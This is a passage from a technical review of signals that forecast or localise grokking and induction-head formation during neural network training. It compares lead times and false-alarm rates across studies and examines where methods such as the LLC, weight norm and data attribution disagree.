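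A long lead can be misleading. In Howe's results, a measure based on the spectrum of the activations, which needed no labels, at first gave a lead of 34,200 steps. On new runs it raised false alarms, and it turned out to detect mainly whether Howe had intervened in a run.

### Curvature of the loss landscape

Several other warning signals for grokking have been tested less thoroughly. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from a checkpoint, Xu takes a step on one batch of examples and then a step on another, then returns to the checkpoint and takes the steps in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points divided by the product of the two step lengths, both measured at the checkpoint.

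A single weight *w* is enough to show the calculation. Batch A has the loss *w*²/2, batch B has the loss 3(*w* − 1)²/2, and training starts from *w* = 2 with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Order | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.8 | 1.56 |
| B, then A | 1.7 | 1.53 |

The end points are 0.03 apart, and the steps from the starting point have lengths 0.2 and 0.3, so the defect is 0.03 / (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.5. If both losses had constant slopes, the order of the steps would make no difference and the defect would be 0, so a high defect indicates a strongly curved loss.

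Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level. The event occurs when test accuracy is at least 98% at three evaluations in a row. Xu tested the alarm on SCAN, where a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and on Dyck, where the transformer tracks how deeply brackets are nested.

| Task | Grokking runs with an alarm before the event | Lead in steps | Lead as a share of time to the event |
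|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 11 of 12 | 800 to 112,000 | 44% to 97% |
| Dyck | 15 of 15 | 200 to 65,000 | 17% to 98% |

In earlier work on arithmetic modulo 97, Xu reported leads of 600 to 1,600 steps, and longer ones at low learning rates.

The lead times are long mostly because the alarm goes off near the start of training, regardless of when the event happens. On SCAN, every alarm came between steps 700 and 3,000, while the events ranged from step 1,700 to step 115,000. The alarm went off at step 1,500 in two runs with the same learning rate, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. The alarm is therefore little help in predicting when grokking will happen.

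Xu fits a power law relating the lead to the time of grokking, with a very close fit on SCAN. But if the alarm always comes early, the lead nearly equals the time of grokking, so a close fit is almost guaranteed.

The alarm could still help predict whether a network will grok, but that depends on how often it gives false alarms, and Xu does not report a rate. In the arithmetic experiments, the curvature also grew 30- to 50-fold in networks without weight decay, which did not grok. That growth more than meets the tenfold part of the rule.

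### Two spectral warnings

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly the activations spread over different directions. They find the share *p* of the total variance in each of *d* directions and compute

spectral entropy = −(sum of *p* log *p*) / log *d*.

The entropy is 1 when four directions have equal shares, and 0.68 when the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Ten one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97 grokked at step 14,360 on average. By the time they grokked, their entropy had fallen from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609.

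In Truong and colleagues' runs, entropy at the moment of grokking averaged 0.609 and ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some runs grokked before their entropy had fallen to 0.609. These results do not support the paper's description of 0.609 as a critical threshold that every run crosses about 1,020 steps before grokking. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which dates the collapse in entropy to the first fall of more than 0.05 within five evaluations. By that rule, the warning came in all ten runs, about 93% of the way to grokking.

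They also estimate the remaining time from how far the entropy is above 0.609. An entropy of 0.70 implies about 4,700 more steps, and 0.65 implies about 1,300. The entropy explains roughly half of the variation in remaining time, far more than the weight norm does in the same runs. For a single run, though, the 95% margin is about ±6,000 steps. The much smaller average error of 3.2% applies to forecasts made just before grokking, when predicting that it would happen immediately would have been even more accurate.

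The signal does not transfer well to other tasks or architectures. When networks learned to compose permutations, the rule gave a warning in only 5 of 10 runs, which the researchers attributed to how quickly those networks grokked. In MLPs, the entropy collapsed but the networks never grokked, so the signal would have given a false alarm.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) reports false alarms. Its signal rises when a network's predictions no longer change in a regular way.

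1. They record the log-probability of the right answer on 100 fixed training examples at each step.
2. They summarise these 100 numbers by 19 quantiles, such as the median.
3. They fit a simple linear rule for how the quantiles change over a short window of training.
4. They measure how far the actual quantiles depart from that rule. This is the residual.

Several alarm rules were tested on modular addition, in 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not. Each rule compares the residual with the run's own baseline.

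| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times the baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times the baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | |

Under the middle rule, which Wang and colleagues chose as their standard, only 4 of the 10 alarms were right. On another set of seeds, the same rule detected none of the grokking runs. They also report that the residual ranks a grokking run above a non-grokking one about 93% of the time. None of the alarms did nearly as well, so a researcher who saw only the 93% figure would greatly overestimate the signal's value as a warning. Wang and colleagues present the signal as a way to find stretches of training that deserve a closer look, which seems the right use.

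### Synergy between neurons

Some information, called synergistic, exists only in a combination of neurons. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, track this with O-information, which is negative when synergy dominates and positive when redundancy dominates.

Two fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match have an O-information of −1 bit. Any two of the three variables are independent, but together they determine the third. Three copies of the same coin flip have an O-information of +1 bit.

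Clauw and colleagues trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 97, with five seeds for each setting. They sorted the 250 hidden neurons into 10 groups with similar activity and searched for the combination of groups with the most synergy. Synergy peaked early in training in networks that grokked and stayed lower in networks with a weight decay of 10 or 50, which never grokked.

This comparison does not show that synergy adds anything to what the researchers already knew. The networks that grokked and those that did not had different weight decay, which alone would have predicted the outcome. Clauw and colleagues set no threshold and report no lead times or false-alarm rate, and they say the idea needs more models and statistical tests.

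### Sorting checkpoints into phases

Researchers can use a statistical model to divide training into phases instead of choosing one signal and a threshold. Hu, Chen and colleagues did this in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023) with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a network is in one of a few hidden states at every checkpoint. Each state has its own typical measurements and probabilities of leading to each of the others.

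1. Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks on addition modulo 113, with different seeds.
2. At each checkpoint they computed 14 general measures of the weights, such as their average size and variance, and put them on a common scale.
3. They fitted hidden Markov models with different numbers of states and kept the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity.
4. They used it to assign every checkpoint to a state and drew the paths that the networks took between states.

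All the networks started in one state and ended in another, but some went there directly and others passed through one or two extra states. Hu and colleagues call these extra states detours because networks that visited them took longer to generalise. After the first state, the weight norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct path, compared with 0.59 or 2.08 on the slower paths. When the researchers added a normalisation layer and used smaller batches, the networks generalised about 30 times faster and all took the same path.

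The share of time that a network spent in each state explained 97.7% of the variation in when it generalised. Hu and colleagues point out that this is not a forecast, because the shares are calculated from the whole run. The figure is also high partly because a network that generalises late must spend longer in the states before generalisation.

*Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* (2026) used the same kind of model to compare 53 measures that require no knowledge of the network's mechanism. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model to each measure's curve over training and checked how well the resulting states matched the real phases. The tasks were modular addition and a multilingual version of it, in which each language's share of the data controls how much the transitions overlap.

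Three measures were most consistently among the best: prediction entropy (how widely the network spreads its probability over possible answers), the effective dimension of the activations according to PCA, and the LLC. Prediction entropy requires only the network's outputs, while the LLC takes much more computation, so the LLC is hard to justify if the aim is just to divide training into phases.

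All 53 measures did worse when transitions overlapped. So did validation accuracy, which records the transitions directly, and the researchers take this as a hint that the hidden Markov model is part of the problem. One likely reason is that it assigns each checkpoint to exactly one state. If the network learns one language between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and another between steps 1,500 and 2,500, it is learning both for 500 steps, and a single curve has no plateau between the two transitions. Large language models learn many things at once, so overlap is probably normal for them.

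### Timing compared

The table gives the first sign as a share of the time to the event, so 0.84 means 84% of the way to the event and a number above 1 means the sign came after it. The studies define the event differently and mostly use different networks, so only two pairs of signals can be compared directly. Howe's previous-token score and loss threshold come from the same 30 runs, and Golwala's class-separation ratio (ILDR) and weight norm come from the same eight.

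| Transition | Method | Study | First sign | Retrospective? | False alarms measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Training settings | Aoyama and colleagues | 0 | No | No |
| Induction | Previous-token score | Howe | 0.85 | No | Yes: 0 of 10 without repetition, 10 of 10 in the second language |
| Induction | Previous-token score plus copying | Howe | | No | Yes: 0 of 33 |
| Induction | Loss threshold | Howe | 0.99 | Threshold chosen afterwards | No |
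| Induction | Fall in the LLC | Hoogland and colleagues | 0.76 | Yes | No |
| Induction | Linear probes | | | | |
| Induction | CKA | | | | |
| Grokking | Early loss oscillations | Notsawo and colleagues | 0.06 in one run | No | No |
| Grokking | Restricted and excluded loss | Nanda and colleagues | 0.15 | Yes | No |
| Grokking | Linear probes | Chou and colleagues | | | No |
| Grokking | CKA | | | | |
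| Grokking | ILDR | Golwala | 0.81 | No | No |
| Grokking | Weight norm | Golwala | 1.09 | No | No |
| Grokking | Peak in the LLC | Cullen and colleagues | | Visible only after the peak | No |
| Grokking | Combined signals, MNIST | Howe | 0.4 of the delay | No | Yes: at most 5% |
| Grokking | Commutator defect, SCAN | Xu | 0.03 to 0.56 | No | No |
| Grokking | Commutator defect, Dyck | Xu | 0.02 to 0.83 | No | No |
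| Grokking | Spectral entropy | Truong and colleagues | 0.93 | No | No rate, but it collapsed in MLPs that never grokked |
| Grokking | Residual of predictions | Wang and colleagues | About 0.7 | No | Yes: 6 of 12 |
| Grokking | Neuron synergy | Clauw and colleagues | | Visible only after the peak | No |
| Grokking | Hidden Markov model of 14 measures | Hu and colleagues | | Yes | No |

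## Where the methods disagree about what happened

In four cases involving induction heads and grokking, two methods imply different accounts of what a network was doing, though in several of these cases the two sides measured different things. Such conflicts are more of a problem than differences in timing between signals from different networks, which are easy to explain.

### Sudden or gradual

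Prefix-matching scores jump when induction heads form. In the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, most of the rise comes between steps 1,200 and 2,000. But *Mechanistic Data Attribution* examines which training examples helped the heads form and, from that evidence, describes the process as steady accumulation.

The method scores each training example by how much it would improve one attention head. For an induction head, the researchers measure how much it raises the logit of the token to be copied in repeated random sequences. They estimate how much each training example would change that measure through its effect on the head's weights. Suppose a head had only two weights, and the measure rose by 3 per unit of the first weight and by 1 per unit of the second. An example that adds 0.02 to the first weight and subtracts 0.01 from the second would score 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05.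 The real calculation also corrects for the curvature of the loss.

In the 14-million-parameter model, the researchers scored all 1,024,000 examples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, then retrained the model. The head formed later when they ignored the gradients of the top-scoring tenth, and sooner when they inserted extra copies of those examples at step 900. Doing the same with random examples had almost no effect. Results were similar in models with up to 160 million parameters. The altered runs eventually reached similar induction scores.

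The top examples were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, code and meaningless strings. Control examples with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens had a weaker effect, so repetition alone does not fully explain the result. The in-context learning score rose and fell with the strength of the heads. The researchers call this causal evidence for the link that Olsson and colleagues proposed, but they accept that hidden confounders are possible. For example, repetitive text might teach a model other ways to use context.

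Three further results led them to the idea of steady accumulation.

- The influential examples were spread evenly over the 100-step intervals they examined.
- They replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier, slightly earlier or later in training. All three replacements worked better than random examples.
- They masked a random 95% of the examples during the transition, so that these had no effect on the weights. The induction score still rose noticeably.

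They conclude that the transition happens once the model has read enough text, and that influential examples shorten the wait.

The even spread is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pythia models read their training text in shuffled order and every interval contains roughly the same mixture. Useful examples would be evenly spread whether the network changed suddenly or gradually. Still, the spread and the replacement test make it unlikely that one unusual batch set off the transition.

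The masking test fits poorly with a literal threshold in tokens, because the head kept developing even though the test cut the supply of text twentyfold. This result makes more sense if most text contains some signal for induction, because a random 5% of a batch would then push the weights in roughly the same direction as the whole batch, with more noise.

A token threshold also implies that halving the batch size should double the number of updates before the transition. Aoyama and colleagues' equation gives an increase of only about 29%. In Howe's runs, however, halving the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and event, which is closer to the prediction.

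*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* varied the time at which a model received the helpful data, not the part of training the data came from. Giving extra weight to repeated patterns just as the induction circuit began to form sped up its formation significantly more than doing so earlier. This is compatible with the replacement test, because the supply of useful examples in the text can stay constant while the network learns more from them at some times than at others. In the toy model of Singh and colleagues, for example, the same data changes one part of the circuit faster once the other parts have grown.

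One result in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* may reflect the same effect. Natural examples helped more when the researchers spread them over steps 900 to 1,400 than when they inserted them all at step 900. The researchers attribute this to a concentrated burst disrupting training, but the later examples may also have been more useful to a partly formed circuit.

The remaining disagreement is over whether examples seen long before the jump count as much as later ones. Researchers could settle this by inserting the same influential examples at step 100, 500, 900 or 1,300 of otherwise identical runs. The speed-up should be similar each time if the examples' effects simply accumulate, as long as the examples arrive before the jump, but later insertions should help more if the network becomes more receptive.

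### How many stages, and where they begin

Olsson and colleagues saw one bump in the loss, while Hoogland and colleagues found four boundaries in the LLC curve. Converting steps to tokens puts these results on the same scale as the Pythia measurements.

| Study | Signal | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Loss bump | 2.5 to 5 |
| Hoogland and colleagues | LLC boundaries | 0.09, 0.65, 0.85 and 1.7 |
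| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | Main rise in the induction score | 2.5 to 4.2 |
| *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* | Influence between repeated tokens begins to grow, then peaks | 0.3 and about 60 |

The loss bump in the models of Olsson and colleagues corresponds most closely to the fourth stage of Hoogland and colleagues' small model, from 0.85 to 1.7 billion tokens, when that model formed its induction heads. All four LLC boundaries come before the bump, but this does not make the LLC an earlier signal, because the small model had already formed its induction heads when the bump began in the other models.

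The late peak in the last row is also a problem for a simple account of stages. The theory behind that study predicts that influence can peak when a network is evenly balanced between two solutions. In Pythia, however, the influence between repeated tokens kept growing long after induction heads had appeared. This influence seems to track the circuit's strength over time better than it marks a single switch.

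The counts of one bump and four boundaries are compatible, because a loss bump requires better predictions on a lot of text, while an LLC boundary requires only that the curve levels off. Hoogland and colleagues expect the LLC to show only large changes and do not claim to have found them all. Later measurements of individual heads split their fourth stage into at least two events, so the number of stages depends partly on how finely researchers measure.

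Asking whether the boundary at step 6,500 (0.65 billion tokens) marks the start of the induction circuit is more useful than counting the stages. Previous-token heads began to form around then, but the timing alone does not show that they caused the turn in the LLC. Researchers could test this by training the same model while preventing any first-layer head from attending strongly to the previous token. If the boundary at step 6,500 disappeared and the one at step 900 remained, the case for a causal link would be much stronger.

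Nanda and colleagues divide grokking into three phases: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. Cullen and colleagues describe it as the network moving between two basins, which are regions of weights around a memorising and a generalising solution. They compare the start and end of the move, while Nanda and colleagues describe what happens in between.

The two accounts would conflict if the network had to jump between separate basins. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the addition circuit grew alongside the memorised answers for about 8,000 epochs while the training loss stayed low. This looks more like movement through a connected low-loss region than a jump over a barrier. Cullen and colleagues also describe movement within the low-loss landscape, so their account does not need a jump.

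However, they do not show where their LLC peak falls within the three phases. Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the modular addition transformer would show this. A peak near epoch 1,400 would suggest that the move between basins begins when memorisation ends, and one near epoch 9,400 would link the move to cleanup. A peak in between would mean that the LLC began to fall while the circuit was still forming.

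### Simpler or more complex

The LLC of Hoogland and colleagues' language model fell while previous-token heads were forming. The LLC measures the whole network, so it may have fallen because the network lost more complexity elsewhere than it gained in those heads. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads* found that some first-layer heads began to lose simple word combinations during this stage, while second-layer heads learned them. It did not show that this reorganisation lowered the overall LLC. Researchers could test the idea by freezing those first-layer heads at step 6,500 and training the rest of the model. If the LLC still fell by the same amount, changes in those heads could not be the cause.

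In grokking, the size of the weights and the LLC conflict. The size of the weights fell throughout circuit formation in Nanda and colleagues' run, but the LLC rose to a peak before it declined in Cullen and colleagues' experiments.

One of these curves comes from a transformer with a weight decay of 1, and the other from a two-layer squaring network with a weight decay of 0.00001. With so little weight decay, the squaring network's weights may not have shrunk at all during the delay. Nobody has shown that the two measures move in opposite directions within one run.

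The local learning coefficient (LLC) and the sum of squared weights could disagree because they measure different properties. Suppose a model multiplies its input by *u* × *v*, and the correct multiplier is 1. The settings (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) give the same answers and have the same LLC of 1/2, but the sum of squared weights is 100.01 for the first and 2 for the second. Weight decay could therefore make the weights much smaller without making the solution any simpler as measured by the LLC.

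A third kind of complexity measure does not depend on the overall size of the weights. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and measured how patterned its weights were.

1. They replaced every weight with one of four symbols, according to which quarter of its layer's weights it belonged to. Halving all the weights would leave the symbols unchanged.
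2. They cut each layer into blocks of four by four symbols.
3. They looked up the complexity of each distinct block in a table based on how often small random programs produce it.
4. They added these values, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of times each block occurs.

If each block has a complexity of 30 bits, 100 different blocks give a total of 3,000 bits. One block repeated 100 times gives only 30 + log₂ 100, or about 36.6 bits.

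This measure stayed high from step 100 to step 1,000, fell sharply by step 10,000, and was lowest at step 100,000. By the end, Zhang and colleagues could bypass the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 with almost no loss of accuracy, but bypassing early or late layers ruined accuracy. This is good evidence that the network became simpler in a way that smaller weights alone cannot explain. But their detailed analysis covers only four checkpoints, which are too far apart to show whether simplification came before generalisation.

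The paper also shows a learning coefficient that collapses during grokking, but in a separate mathematical model. That model explicitly penalizes the number of active weights, and the researchers acknowledge that this penalty produces the sharp change. They approximate the coefficient as half the number of active weights, so it falls from about 4,700 to about 49 when a full 97 × 97 grid shrinks to its diagonal. The model illustrates the simplification account but adds no evidence about the transformer's LLC.

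To resolve the conflict, researchers need to measure the weight norm, LLC and restricted loss in the same grokking run, preferably at several strengths of weight decay. If the network keeps its stored answers while it builds the addition circuit, the LLC might rise even as the weights shrink, because the network is using both. If the LLC fell from the end of memorisation onwards, the peak in the squaring networks would be specific to those networks.

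### What is late in grokking

Test accuracy could stay low because the network has not yet formed a useful representation, because it has formed one but its last layer does not use it well, or because memorised components still interfere. Different methods have produced evidence for each explanation.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) supports the view that the representation forms late. The researchers added a training pressure towards the task's true structure and compared it with an equally strong pressure towards a shuffled structure. With the true structure, representations of held-out questions with the same answer began to grow similar thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped, and the jump came as this change was finishing. With the shuffled structure, this similarity did not appear until late in training.

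In the 95 runs, no network generalised before its representation measures had moved. The researchers changed the representation and the delay before generalisation changed with it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation in ordinary runs. They also report that every run that completed the rise in its Fourier measure generalised. That may not hold in other settings, since Howe found arithmetic runs that formed the relevant structure but never generalised.

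The study also shows how CKA can mislead. One control run matched only the norm and never formed the task's structure. Its representation stopped changing after memorisation, so its CKA with its own final representation was high. Someone who saw only that score might think the network had reached its final solution early.

Chou and colleagues found that the representation improves slowly, which contradicts a strict version of a well-known account of grokking. In that account, training moves from a "lazy" period, when the features barely change, to a "rich" period, when they change much more. The classes should therefore not become easier to separate before test accuracy rises.

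Chou and colleagues also attribute the delay in generalisation to the readout's bias towards the training examples. In the MLP that learned to compose permutations, this bias peaked at about the time training accuracy reached 100%. Their explanation combines a slowly developing representation with a biased readout, but the bias alone does not show that a better readout would have generalised during the plateau.

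The evidence for late removal is that, even before cleanup, Nanda and colleagues' network did better on test questions when they kept only the frequencies the addition circuit uses.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* shows mathematically how much leftover memorisation can matter. Its model predicts one of two labels from one useful feature and *d* irrelevant ones. Let θ be the strength of the useful feature in the prediction, where 1 is the correct value, and let ‖*w*‖ be the size of the weights on the irrelevant features. Then

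test accuracy = Φ(θ / ‖*w*‖),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. With *n* training examples and no weight decay, the irrelevant weights quickly settle near a size of (1 − θ)√(*d* / (*n* − *d*)). They then shrink as θ grows, because there is less left for them to explain. The table applies these formulas to 400 training examples.

| Strength of the useful feature, θ | Test accuracy with 360 irrelevant features | Test accuracy with 395 irrelevant features |
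|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 0.95 | Nearly 100% | 98% |

At θ = 0.8, both models have learned the useful feature equally well, but one is right 91% of the time and the other only 67%. This difference comes entirely from the leftover weights and is largest when there are almost as many irrelevant features as examples, because the model can use noise to nearly fit the training labels. The delay also occurs without weight decay, so cleanup does not always depend on it.

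This model cannot show that removal is the main cause of delay in modular addition, because it receives the useful feature as an input, whereas a network that learns addition has to construct its own representation. Zhang and colleagues found that, in a network that learns addition, the number embeddings formed a ring over roughly the same period as the weights became simpler. That timing fits both a late representation and late removal.

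The explanations differ on which repair would work in the middle of the plateau. Researchers could take checkpoints from one run and try two repairs on separate copies of each. In one copy, they would train a new readout on the frozen activations. In the other, they would keep only the addition circuit's contribution to the logits.

| Result on held-out questions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
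| Both repairs work | The useful information is present, but the original readout mixes it with memorised answers |
| Only the new readout works | The information is present, but the network does not yet turn it into the right logits |
| Only keeping the circuit works | The circuit is present, but a new readout cannot separate it from memorised components |
| Neither works | The representation is not ready |

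The answer could change during the plateau, with neither repair working at first and both working later. Chou and colleagues already train new readouts on networks that learn addition modulo 113, and Nanda and colleagues isolate the circuit in a transformer trained on the same task. A comparison of the two repairs at the same checkpoints is still missing.
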